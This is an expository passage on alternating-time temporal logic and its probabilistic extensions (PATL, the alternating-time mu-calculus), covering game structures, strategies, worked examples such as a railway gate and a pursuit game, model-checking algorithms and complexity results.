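# Alternating-time temporal logic and its probabilistic extensions: what PATL, the probabilistic alternating-time mu-calculus and Probabilistic Strategy Logic can express, and which strategies they assume

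## Agents, moves, chance and strategies

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about whatever the other agents do. It is a temporal logic, meaning a logic for reasoning about change over time, and is mainly used to check the design of computer systems with several independent parts. Older temporal logics can express that something happens in every possible run of a system, or in at least one. ATL can also express that some of the parts can make it happen. For example, an engineer can write a formula that is true exactly when the controller of a railway gate can keep a train out for ever, however the train behaves. ATL dates from 1997, and *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) gives the full account.

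ATL expresses only guarantees. Many systems also involve chance, because a sensor fails, a network drops a message, or an agent tosses a coin to stay unpredictable. Three families of logics therefore add probability. Probabilistic ATL (PATL) puts a bound on the probability that a whole run succeeds, while the probabilistic alternating-time mu-calculus (PAMC) puts the bound on each single step. Probabilistic Strategy Logic (PSL) can name strategies and compare the probabilities they produce. In all of these logics, several agents choose at once, and their choices, sometimes together with chance, determine what happens next.

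### Game structures

The models of ATL are *game structures*. A game structure has a finite set of agents and a finite set of states, and in every state each agent has at least one available move. All agents choose their moves simultaneously, and these choices form a *joint move*. A transition function determines the next state from the current state and the joint move. Each state also has a list of propositions, the basic facts that hold in it, such as "the train is in the gate".

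Alur and colleagues illustrate the definition with two processes, a and b, that each control a switch. Both switches are off at first, and a process can turn its own switch on but never off again. The two switches give four possible states. In the starting state, each process has two moves, leaving its switch off or turning it on, so there are four joint moves, each leading to a different state. Once a has turned its switch on, its only move is to leave it on.

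Now suppose that b may set its switch either way at every step. It can guarantee that the two switches stay equal forever only if its choice can depend on what a does in the same step. The same sequences of states are possible whether or not b has this ability, so the possible runs alone do not determine what each agent can achieve.

In a *turn-based* structure, only one agent has a real choice in each state. The railway gate is turn-based because the train first decides whether to request entry, and the controller then grants, refuses or postpones the request.

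In a *stochastic game structure*, a joint move determines a probability distribution over next states rather than a single next state. For example, a robot that steps forward on a wet floor might reach the next square with probability 0.9 and stay where it is with probability 0.1. An ordinary game structure is the special case in which one next state always has probability 1. If only one agent has any choice, the model is a Markov decision process, and if none does, it is a *Markov chain*, a process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems*, obtain Markov chains by restricting their general definition to a single agent with a single action.

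### Paths and goals

A *path* is an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … in which some joint move can lead from each state to the next. A *history* is a finite prefix of a path and represents the play so far. Some papers call a path a "computation" or a "play", and a history a "track".

Goals are statements about paths. In the following table A and B stand for properties that a state may have.

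| Goal | Symbol | When a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| next A | X A | A holds at s₁ |
| eventually A | F A | A holds at some state of the path, possibly s₀ |
| always A | G A | A holds at every state of the path |
| A until B | A U B | B holds at some state, and A holds at every state before it |
| A release B | A R B | at every state, either B holds or A has held at some earlier state |

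"Release" is the least familiar of the five. Suppose A is "the guard shows a key" and B is "the door is locked". Then "A release B" means that the door stays locked up to and including the moment when the guard shows the key, or for ever if that moment never comes. "A until B", by contrast, fails on a path where B never comes true. The two are related, because "A release B" holds on a path exactly when "not-A until not-B" fails on it. "Eventually A" is an abbreviation for "true until A", and "always A" for "false release A".

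Goals can also be nested. For example, "always eventually A" holds on a path where A is true infinitely often. ATL allows only one temporal operator in each statement about ability, while its extension ATL* allows any combination.

### The pursuit game

A pursuer and an evader each pick left or right at the same moment. If the picks match, the pursuer catches the evader; otherwise, they pick again. The game has two states, *free* and *caught*, and starts in *free*.

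| Current state | Pursuer picks | Evader picks | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | left | left | caught |
| free | left | right | free |
| free | right | left | free |
| free | right | right | caught |
| caught | anything | anything | caught |

The game comes from *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007), where one player throws snowballs at one of two windows and the other has to stand behind one of them. The pursuer's goal is "eventually caught", and the evader's is "always free". Every path either stays in *free* for ever or moves to *caught* after some number of rounds and remains there. The rules involve no chance, so any randomness has to come from the players.

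### Strategies

A *strategy* specifies what an agent does after each possible history. In the original definition of ATL, it is a function from histories to moves. In the probabilistic logics, it is usually a function from histories to probability distributions over moves, and the agent draws its move from that distribution.

In the pursuit game, histories in which the evader is still free differ only in the number of rounds played. A deterministic strategy for the pursuer is therefore an infinite list of lefts and rights, and a randomised one is an infinite list of probabilities of going left.

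Much of what follows depends on which strategies an author allows, and there are three choices to make:

- A *deterministic* strategy always picks a single move, while a *randomised* one picks a distribution, which keeps an opponent who knows the strategy from predicting the move.
- A *memoryless* strategy depends only on the current state, while an agent with *perfect recall* can let its choice depend on the whole history it has observed.
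- Under *perfect information* every agent sees the exact state, while under *imperfect information* an agent cannot tell some states apart and needs a *uniform* strategy, one that makes the same choice in situations which look the same to it.

*Probabilistic Strategy Logic* (2019), the paper that introduced PSL, also defines finite-memory strategies, which fall between memoryless strategies and those with unlimited memory. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can carry them out. A pursuer that alternates between left and right needs one bit of memory. A memoryless pursuer must go left with the same probability in every round. If it is also deterministic, it has only two strategies, "always left" and "always right".

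In *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability*, Mu, Motamed and colleagues (2024) give an example of imperfect information in which a second agent may copy a sender's message. After the message is sent, the second agent may or may not have copied it, and the sender observes the same thing in both cases. Remembering the past does not help, because the two histories also look the same to the sender. A uniform strategy must therefore prescribe the same action in both cases, even if the sender would rather send again in one and stop in the other.

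Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies*, represent imperfect information with a relation for each agent that links the states it cannot tell apart. They also require that an agent has the same moves available in linked states, because otherwise it could tell those states apart by checking which moves it has.

A *coalition* is a set of agents that choose their strategies together to reach a common goal. A strategy for a coalition consists of one strategy for each member.

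### From strategies to probabilities

Once every agent has a strategy, nobody has anything left to decide, and only chance remains. The model has become a Markov chain. For memoryless strategies σ₁, …, σₙ, one for each of n agents, the probability of going from state s to state s′ is

P(s, s′) = Σₘ T(s, m)(s′) · σ₁(s)(m₁) · … · σₙ(s)(mₙ).

The sum runs over all joint moves m = (m₁, …, mₙ). The factor σᵢ(s)(mᵢ) is the probability that agent i picks mᵢ in state s, and T(s, m)(s′) is the probability that m then leads to s′. Under imperfect information, the formula is the same except that each σᵢ takes agent i's observation of s instead of s.

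Suppose the pursuer goes left with probability 3/4 in every round and the evader with probability 1/3. Both pick left with probability 3/4 · 1/3 = 1/4, and both pick right with probability 1/4 · 2/3 = 1/6. So the chain moves from *free* to *caught* with probability 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12 and stays in *free* with probability 7/12.

Each goal now has a probability, which is 5/12 for "next caught". The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so two escapes followed by a capture have probability 7/12 · 7/12 · 5/12, or about 0.14. These probabilities determine the probability of every goal built from the operators in the table above. The evader survives n rounds with probability (7/12)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so "eventually caught" has probability 1. It is still not certain in the strict sense, because the path that stays in *free* for ever is possible,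 even though it has probability 0.

That figure depends on both the pursuer's strategy and the evader's. If the pursuer always goes left and the evader always goes right, the probability of capture is 0. A statement about ability therefore has to quantify over the strategies of both sides: the coalition has a strategy such that, for every strategy of the other agents, the probability of the goal meets a given *threshold*, such as "at least 0.9".

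If the agents have perfect recall, the chain still exists, but its states are the histories, as *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* explains, and there are infinitely many of them. With memoryless strategies, the original states suffice and the chain is finite, which is one reason so many positive results concern memoryless agents.

The multiplication in the formula also assumes that each agent tosses its own coin. Two coalition members who randomise separately cannot both go left half of the time and both go right the other half, because they will sometimes choose different directions. To do that, they would need a shared coin that their opponents cannot see. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* that the original definitions of PATL and PAMC give each agent a separate coin, while the proofs in the same papers treat the coalition as a single player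 with a shared one. This makes no difference in the pursuit game, where each side has only one member, but it can change what a published result means for larger coalitions.

### Model checking, satisfiability and expressive power

*Model checking* means deciding whether a given formula holds in a given state of a given model. A program does this automatically and, unlike testing and simulation, takes every possible behaviour into account. Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, adds that for stochastic games, model checking can also produce the strategies themselves, so the same method can be used to design a controller as well as verify one.

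*Satisfiability* is the task of deciding whether a formula holds in at least one model. An engineer can use it before building a system, for example to check whether thirty requirements contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues name debugging such specifications among the intended uses.

Logic B is at least as expressive as logic A if every formula of A has a counterpart in B that is true in exactly the same states of the same models. B is strictly more expressive if the converse also fails, and the two are *incomparable* if each has a formula with no counterpart in the other. A common way to prove that a formula has no counterpart in a logic is to find two situations where the formula is true in only one, but every formula of the logic has the same truth value in both.

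Adding the operator "release" to ATL with only "next", "always" and "until" makes the logic strictly more expressive, as Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008) proved in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*. On a single path, "A release B" means the same as "either always B, or B until both A and B hold". But a coalition may be able to guarantee that one of these alternatives comes true without being able to guarantee either one in particular, because the opponents' moves decide which it will be.

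### How hard a problem is

Results about model checking and satisfiability usually place the problem in a complexity class, which bounds how fast the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the size of the input.

| Class | What it means |
|---|---|
| P | the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size |
| NP, co-NP | every "yes" answer (for co-NP, every "no" answer) has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time |
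| UP, co-UP | the same as NP and co-NP, but with never more than one such proof |
| Δ₂ᴾ, Δ₃ᴾ | polynomial time with the help of a subroutine that solves NP problems (for Δ₃ᴾ, problems one level harder) at no cost |
| ∃ℝ | no harder than deciding whether some real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities |
| PSPACE | polynomial memory, with no separate limit on time |
| EXPTIME, 2EXPTIME | exponential time; time exponential in an exponential |
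| EXPSPACE, 3EXPSPACE | exponential memory; memory given by a tower of three exponentials |

A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Some problems are outside every class in the table because they are *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that model checking PATL is undecidable when agents have unlimited memory and see only part of the state.

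The complexity of ATL model checking depends on how the input describes the transitions. A table of all joint moves for ten agents with two moves each has 1,024 entries per state, and every further agent doubles it. Laroussinie and colleagues showed that model checking is in P if the input lists every transition, but Δ₃ᴾ-complete if short formulas describe the transitions instead.

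## ATL, ATL* and the alternating-time mu-calculus: what a coalition can guarantee

ATL adds one operator, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, to propositional logic. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if the coalition A has a strategy that guarantees the goal ψ whatever the other agents do. In ATL, ψ must consist of a single temporal operator applied to ATL formulas. The basic forms are therefore ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ₁ U φ₂), and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ is short for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(true U φ).

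Alur and colleagues define the operator using *outcomes*. Given a state and one deterministic strategy for each member of A, the outcomes are all the paths from that state on which the members of A follow their strategies and the other agents make any moves they like. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in the state if the members of A have such strategies for which every outcome satisfies ψ.

The order of the quantifiers matters. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that there is a strategy for A such that, for all replies, ψ holds. In the earlier example, processes a and b each have a switch that is off at first. Process b cannot guarantee that the switches are equal after one step, because whichever setting b chooses, a may choose the other. So ⟨⟨b⟩⟩X(equal) is false. Reversing the quantifiers would give a true statement, because for every move of a there is a move of b that matches it.

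Computation tree logic (CTL), which ATL extends, has only two path quantifiers, and both are special cases of ATL's coalition operator. If the coalition is empty, nobody follows a strategy, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ means that ψ holds on all paths. If the coalition is the set A of all agents, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that ψ holds on at least one path.

Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference between CTL and ATL with a requirement for the Gigamax, a shared-memory multiprocessor: no processor a should ever be locked out of a memory cell. The engineers who verified the design had written this in CTL, requiring that from every reachable state some path leads to a state where a can read and some path to one where it can write. The CTL formula holds even if a gets access only when all the other processors cooperate. The ATL formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write) requires that a can always get access eventually,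 whatever the other processors do.

### When neither side can guarantee its goal

In the pursuit game with deterministic strategies, the evader can reply to any list of lefts and rights the pursuer chooses with the same list reversed entry by entry. The pursuer then never catches the evader, so ⟨⟨pursuer⟩⟩F caught is false in the state *free*. The formula ⟨⟨evader⟩⟩G free is also false there, because the pursuer can reply to any list the evader chooses with one that starts with the same side. Neither argument requires a player to guess the other's list, because the definition covers every possible reply.

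It follows that A may be unable to enforce ψ even when the others cannot prevent it. If A can enforce ψ, though, the others cannot prevent it. A game is *determined* if one side or the other always has a winning strategy. Turn-based games are determined, while games with simultaneous moves often are not.

Laroussinie and colleagues found that an earlier model-checking algorithm wrongly took the lack of a strategy for A as proof that the opponents had one. This error had put the problem in too low a complexity class. A's lack of a strategy means only that the opponents have an answer to each of A's moves, and they may need to know the move before they can choose the answer.

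### Computing ability backwards

ATL is cheap to check because long-term ability reduces to ability over a single step:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p = p ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p.

In words, A can bring about p eventually if p is true already, or if A can force the next state to be one from which it can bring about p eventually. To see that the right side implies the left, suppose that A has such a forcing move. It makes the move, observes which state has come up, and continues with a strategy that works from there. The argument assumes that the members of A can see the state, and the equation fails when they cannot. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, gives the corresponding equations for "always" and "until":

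- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p = p ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p U q) = q ∨ (p ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p U q))

An equation of this kind can have several solutions. In the pursuit game, the set {caught} solves the equation for ⟨⟨pursuer⟩⟩F caught, but so does {free, caught}, since the next state is one of the two whatever the pursuer does. The right solution for "eventually" is the smallest one, because the coalition must reach its goal after finitely many steps. For "always", the right solution is the largest.

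A program can find the smallest solution by working backwards from the goal. It starts with the set of states where p is true and repeatedly adds every state from which A can force the next state into the set. The set is complete when there are no more states to add.

The railway gate that Alur and colleagues use as an example has four states.

| State | Who chooses | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
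| away | train | away, asking |
| asking | controller | granted, away, asking |
| granted | train | inside, away |
| inside | controller | inside, away |

The next table shows the computation of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F inside for three coalitions.

| Round | A = controller | A = train | A = train and controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | inside | inside | inside |
| 1 | adds nothing | adds granted | adds granted |
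| 2 | | adds nothing | adds asking |
| 3 | | | adds away |

For the train alone, the first round adds *granted*, because the train chooses there and can enter. The second round adds neither *asking* nor *away*. Adding *asking* would require all of the controller's options to lead into the set, but the controller can refuse, and from *away* the train can only stay or ask. The train can therefore get inside on its own only once it has permission. Together, the two agents can bring the train inside from any state.

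For "always", the program starts with all states where p is true and repeatedly removes those from which A cannot keep the next state in the set. To find where the controller can keep the train out forever, it starts with *away*, *asking* and *granted*. The first round removes *granted*, because the train could enter from there. The second removes nothing, so the answer is *away* and *asking*. These are exactly the states from which the train cannot guarantee that it enters, as is always the case in a turn-based game.

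The same computation on the pursuit game gives {caught} for the pursuer's goal. For the evader's goal, it starts with {free} and removes *free* in the first round, which leaves the empty set, so *free* is in neither answer.

Each round before the last adds or removes at least one state, so the number of rounds is at most the number of states plus one. Alur and colleagues show that, with suitable bookkeeping, the check takes time proportional to m·ℓ, where m is the number of transitions in the structure and ℓ is the length of the formula. A formula with several ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ operators needs one computation for each, starting with the innermost.

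The computation also produces a strategy. Whenever a round adds a state, the program can record the move that forces the next state into the earlier set. That move depends only on the current state, so the strategy is memoryless. Jamroga proves that any ATL formula is true for agents with perfect recall exactly when it is true for memoryless agents. The proof unfolds the game into a tree whose nodes are histories. A strategy with perfect recall in the game is a memoryless strategy in the tree, and the game and the tree satisfy the same ATL formulas.

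### ATL*: any combination of goals

ATL* removes the restriction on ψ. Temporal operators can be nested and combined with "and", "or" and "not" in any way before ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ applies to the result. This makes it possible to state a goal that depends on an assumption about the opponents. The train cannot force its way in from *away*, because the controller may refuse for ever. But the following ATL* formula is true there:

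⟨⟨train⟩⟩((GF asking → GF granted) → F inside).

GF means "infinitely often". The train can ensure that it gets inside, provided that the controller grants requests infinitely often if it receives them infinitely often. The train's strategy is to request entry whenever it is away and to enter as soon as it has permission.

ATL cannot express even the simpler formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩GF p. Laroussinie and colleagues derive this from the single-agent case, where ATL is the same logic as CTL, which is known to have no formula for "some path visits p infinitely often".

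Other ATL* formulas do have an ATL equivalent, but a longer one. In Jamroga's example, two robots push a carriage between three positions and must visit all three. ATL* expresses this goal as ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(F pos₀ ∧ F pos₁ ∧ F pos₂). An ATL formula must spell out the possible orders, stating for each that the robots can reach one position, from there a second, and from there the third. The length of such translations grows exponentially with the number of goals.

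Memory also makes a difference in ATL*. Suppose a single robot can either clean or deliver, and returns to its starting state after each task. With perfect recall it can do one and then the other, so ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩(F clean ∧ F delivered) is true. A memoryless robot makes the same choice every time it is back at the start, so the formula is false for it.

### The alternating-time mu-calculus

The alternating-time mu-calculus (AMC) has only one temporal operator, the one-step ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X, and uses fixed points to express properties over an unbounded number of steps. A variable Z stands for a set of states. The formula μZ.φ denotes the smallest set that solves the equation Z = φ, and νZ.φ denotes the largest. Every occurrence of Z must lie under an even number of negations, which ensures that enlarging Z never removes states from φ and therefore that both sets exist. In a finite structure, a program can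 find either set by evaluating φ repeatedly, starting from the empty set for the least fixed point and from the set of all states for the greatest, as in the railway example.

| Goal | AMC formula |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p | μZ.(p ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X Z) |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p | νZ.(p ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X Z) |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p U q) | μZ.(q ∨ (p ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X Z)) |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p R q) | νZ.(q ∧ (p ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X Z)) |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩GF p | νY.μZ.(⟨⟨A⟩⟩X Z ∨ (p ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X Y)) |

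The last formula has one fixed point inside another. For a given set Y, the inner fixed point collects the states from which A can reach a p-state where it can force the next state into Y. The outer one shrinks Y until it equals the set the inner one collects. From any state in this final set, A can reach p and be back in the set one step later, so it can reach p again and again. The two fixed points depend on each other. The *alternation depth* of a formula is the length of the longest chain of μ and ν operators that depend on each other in this way. It is 2 here and 1 for the other formulas in the table.

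Every ATL* formula has an equivalent in AMC, but Alur and colleagues warn against deriving it by taking a formula for "there is a path" and replacing each "some next state" with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X. In the pursuit game, for example, some path satisfies "next caught or next free" exactly when some next state is *caught* or some next state is *free*. But ⟨⟨pursuer⟩⟩(X caught ∨ X free) is true in *free*, while ⟨⟨pursuer⟩⟩X caught and ⟨⟨pursuer⟩⟩X free are both false there, because the evader decides which of the two comes next.

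AMC can also express properties that ATL* cannot. An example is

νZ.(p ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X Z),

which is true if A can make sure that p holds now and after every even number of steps. What happens after an odd number of steps does not matter. A guard who has to report in every second round has a duty of this kind.

Structures in which nobody has a choice and there is only one path show that ATL* has no such formula. Suppose the path has n states where p is true, then one where p is false, and then stays forever in a state where p is true. Counting from 0, the state where p is false is at position n, so the property holds exactly when n is odd. With only one path, the operators ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ make no difference, and an ATL* formula amounts to a combination of "next" and "until". If it contains k "next" operators, it has the same truth value for every n greater than k, because "until" can look ahead any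 distance but cannot count the steps. The formula therefore cannot distinguish odd n from even n.

### The missing "release"

The original ATL has no equivalent of "release" because games with simultaneous moves need not be determined. In a turn-based game, a coalition A can enforce "p release q" exactly when the other players cannot enforce "not-p until not-q", which the original ATL can express. In other games, the two statements are not equivalent in general.

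To prove that no other formula works either, Laroussinie and colleagues constructed an infinite series of pairs of states. In the second state of each pair, the first player has one extra move. By always choosing it, the player can ensure that a holds for ever or until b comes true, which is a "release" property. In the first state, the opponent can defeat every strategy for this goal. Yet original ATL formulas of length at most i have the same truth value in both states of the i-th pair, so no original ATL formula of any length can express "release". A single pair would not be enough, because two states that satisfy the same original ATL formulas also satisfy the same formulas with "release".

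Laroussinie and colleagues recommend including "release" in the definition of ATL. Adding "release" does not make model checking harder, since it needs just one more fixed point of the same kind. Later definitions often follow this advice. For example, Zhang and colleagues list "release" among the basic operators of PATL.

### Strategies that agents may abandon

ATL operators can be nested, as in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G ⟨⟨B⟩⟩F p. When the inner operator is evaluated, the strategy that A chose for the outer one no longer applies. The members of B, including any who also belong to A, choose new strategies, and everyone else may do anything.

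This can make a formula true that looks contradictory. In the railway example, the following formula is true in the state *away*:

⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G(¬inside ∧ ⟨⟨train, controller⟩⟩F inside).

The controller can keep the train out forever while it always remains possible for the two agents to bring it in together. The controller satisfies the outer part of the formula by refusing every request. The inner part concerns what the two agents could do if the controller gave up that strategy.

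Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, call such strategies revocable and study the alternative in which a choice is final. Jamroga explains that choosing a strategy in that version removes all the coalition's other moves from the model before the goal is evaluated. The railway formula is then false, because once the controller commits to keeping the train out, no remaining path lets the train in. A more flexible version keeps each strategy in force until the agent chooses a new one in a nested operator. Satisfiability is undecidable for that version, even with only the simple goals of ATL.

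The cleaning robot has no single memoryless strategy that achieves F clean ∧ F delivered. But ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F(clean ∧ ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F delivered) is true even without memory, because strategies are revocable and the inner operator lets the robot switch to another one after cleaning.

A nested operator in ATL* starts afresh from the current state, so it discards the path that led there as well as the earlier strategy. *Relentful Strategic Reasoning in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Mogavero, Murano and Vardi, notes that the path is lost and describes a variant that keeps it available, so that agents can change their goals and strategies in light of what has happened.

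⟨⟨A⟩⟩ is also limited because it always combines "there is a strategy" with "on all outcomes". Alur and colleagues define a *game logic* that separates the two. It can express, for instance, that an agent has a single strategy that allows one outcome where p is always true and another where q is always true. No formula of ATL* or AMC is equivalent to this. But game logic cannot express everything that AMC can, so the two are incomparable. Probabilistic Strategy Logic takes the separation of strategies from outcomes further by naming strategies.

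### What model checking costs

The complexity of ATL model checking depends on the input format, which determines how hard each backward step is. In each step, the algorithm must decide whether coalition A has a joint move such that every reply leads into a given set. If the input lists all joint moves, the algorithm can look them up. If short formulas describe the transitions instead, the step is as hard as deciding whether some values of one group of variables make a formula true for all values of another group. ATL model checking needs a polynomial number of these steps, which puts the problem in Δ₃ᴾ when transitions are given by formulas.

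Laroussinie and colleagues also treat a third format, in which Alur and colleagues first defined ATL in 1997. Each move is a set of states, and the joint move leads to the one state common to all the chosen sets. In this format, the single step is NP-complete and model checking is Δ₂ᴾ-complete.

| Logic | All transitions listed | Short formulas describe the transitions |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | P-complete, time proportional to m·ℓ | Δ₃ᴾ-complete |
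| AMC, alternation depth 1 | P-complete, time proportional to m·ℓ | Δ₃ᴾ-complete |
| AMC | in UP ∩ co-UP | in EXPTIME |
| ATL* | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

For the full AMC, the algorithm of Alur and colleagues takes time on the order of (m·ℓ)^(d+1), where d is the alternation depth. This running time is polynomial for any fixed d but exponential if d grows with the formula, though engineers rarely need formulas with many alternations.

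For ATL*, the format does not affect the complexity of model checking, which comes from the goal ψ. The algorithm builds two automata that read infinite trees. One accepts the trees in which every path satisfies ψ, and the other accepts the trees of outcomes that strategies of A can produce. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true if both automata accept the same tree. The size of the first automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of ψ. If the formula has a fixed length and only the game structure grows, the problem is in P. According to Jamroga, restricting the agents to memoryless strategies lowers the complexity from 2EXPTIME to PSPACE, because a program can then try the finitely many strategies one by one.

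AMC is more expressive than ATL* yet easier to check because the complexity is measured in the length of the formula, and the AMC equivalent of a short ATL* formula can be very long. A polynomial-time translation from ATL* to AMC would give an exponential-time algorithm for a 2EXPTIME-complete problem, which is impossible.

Zhang and colleagues note that satisfiability for AMC is in EXPTIME. ATL formulas become only slightly longer when translated into AMC, so the same bound holds for ATL.

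## PATL: a bound on the probability that the whole run succeeds

Probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic (PATL) keeps the coalition operator of ATL but relaxes the guarantee. The coalition no longer has to make its goal come true on every path. It only has to keep the probability of the goal on the right side of a threshold. Chen and Lu (2007), in *Probabilistic Alternating-Time Temporal Logic and Model Checking Algorithm*, introduced the logic by combining ATL with probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which puts thresholds on probabilities in systems without competing agents. PATL has state formulas φ and path formulas ψ, which take the following forms:

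φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[ψ]⋈r

ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ | φ R φ

Here p is a proposition, A is a coalition, r is a number from 0 to 1, and ⋈ stands for one of the signs <, ≤, =, ≥ and >. For example, ⟨⟨train⟩⟩[F inside]≥0.9 means that the train can get inside with probability at least 0.9, whatever the controller does. In general, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[ψ]⋈r is true in a state s if

there is a strategy for A such that, for all strategies of the other agents, the probability that a path from s satisfies ψ is ⋈ r.

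Strategies may be randomised, and all agents have perfect recall and see the current state. PATL* has the same state formulas but allows any combination of temporal operators in ψ, as ATL* does. In PATL*, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[GF p]≥1 means that A can make p true infinitely often with probability 1.

The threshold applies to the whole path, not to each step. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of failing at every step, and nobody can change that. The probability that it is still working after n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0, so [G working]≥0.9 is false for every coalition.

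### The pursuit game with coins

In the pursuit game, neither side can guarantee its goal with deterministic strategies. Randomised strategies change this. If the pursuer goes left with probability p and the evader with probability q, the probability of a catch in the next round is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For p = 1/2, this probability is 1/2 for every q. For any other p, the evader can reduce it below 1/2 by always choosing the side the pursuer picks less often. The highest probability the pursuer can guarantee is therefore 1/2, so ⟨⟨pursuer⟩⟩[X caught]≥0.5 is true in *free*, and the same formula with any higher threshold is false.

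If the pursuer tosses a fair coin in every round, the evader survives n rounds with probability (1/2)ⁿ, whatever strategy it uses, including one that depends on earlier rounds. The pursuer catches it within n rounds with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, and eventually with probability 1. So ⟨⟨pursuer⟩⟩[F caught]≥1 is true, although the ATL formula ⟨⟨pursuer⟩⟩F caught is false.

The *value* of a goal for a coalition is the highest probability of achieving it that the coalition can guarantee, or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing. *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (Zhang and Pang, 2010) uses a general theorem that, in such games, the value of ψ for A and the value of "not ψ" for the other agents add up to 1. In the pursuit game, the values are 1/2 and 1/2 for a catch in the next round, and 1 and 0 for an eventual catch. ATL has a gap between what one side can enforce and what the other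 can prevent, but this gap disappears when the players may randomise and the goal is a probability.

### From a goal to its opposite

Once all strategies are fixed, the probabilities of ψ and "not ψ" add up to 1. A strategy that makes ψ at least 90% likely therefore also makes "not ψ" at most 10% likely. As Zhang and Pang prove, this gives an equivalence for every threshold:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩[ψ]≥r is true exactly when ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[¬ψ]≤1−r is true.

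The same holds for > and <. Since "p release q" is the opposite of "not-p until not-q", PATL needs no separate operator for it:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩[p R q]≥r = ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[¬p U ¬q]≤1−r.

Both sides of the translation use the same coalition and the same strategy. ATL has no such translation because it cannot state that a coalition keeps something unlikely. Chen, Forejt and colleagues point out this contrast in *Automatic verification of competitive stochastic systems* (2013). Chen and Lu nevertheless list "release" as a basic operator, while Zhang and Pang define it through "until".

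"A can keep the probability at or below r" is not equivalent to "A cannot raise it above r", because A may be able to do either. In the railway example, the train may enter or leave in the state *granted*. The formula ⟨⟨train⟩⟩[F inside]≤0 is true there because the train can leave and never ask again, but ¬⟨⟨train⟩⟩[F inside]>0 is false because the train can also enter at once.

### Why "exactly r" disappeared

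Chen and Lu allow thresholds of the form "exactly r" but leave their treatment to a technical report. Zhang and Pang, like Chen and colleagues, allow only <, ≤, > and ≥. They probably omit "exactly r" because it does not fit the usual method of computing the best probability a coalition can guarantee and comparing it with r.

Suppose a coalition has two moves. After the first, the opponents decide whether it wins with probability 1/2 or 1; after the second, whether it wins with probability 0 or 1/2. The coalition can guarantee at least 1/2 by choosing the first move, and at most 1/2 by choosing the second. But it cannot guarantee exactly 1/2, because the opponents can still change the probability whether it chooses one move or mixes the two. A strategy satisfies "exactly r" only if the coalition wins with probability r whatever the opponents do. The pursuer's fair coin achieves this for the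 next round, but most games have no such strategy.

### Computing the value when agents take turns

A model checker for PATL starts with the innermost formulas and works outwards, as for ATL. Chen and colleagues use a nested formula to study a network of sensors that have to agree on the best of several targets. The inner formula is true in states from which a coalition can, with probability above 0.9, get all sensors to choose the best target within ten steps. The outer formula concerns the probability of reaching such a state within n steps. The model checker finds the states where the inner formula is true, marks them with a new proposition, and then treats the outer formula as an ordinary reachability goal.

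For each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, the program merges the members of A into one player and all other agents into a second. It then computes the value of the goal for the first player in every state. For "eventually goal" in a turn-based game, it starts with 1 in the goal states and 0 elsewhere, and updates all other states repeatedly:

xₖ(s) = the maximum over moves a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′), if A chooses in s,

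and the minimum over the same sums if an opponent chooses. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that move a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. This method is called *value iteration*. After k rounds, xₖ(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal within k steps that A can guarantee.

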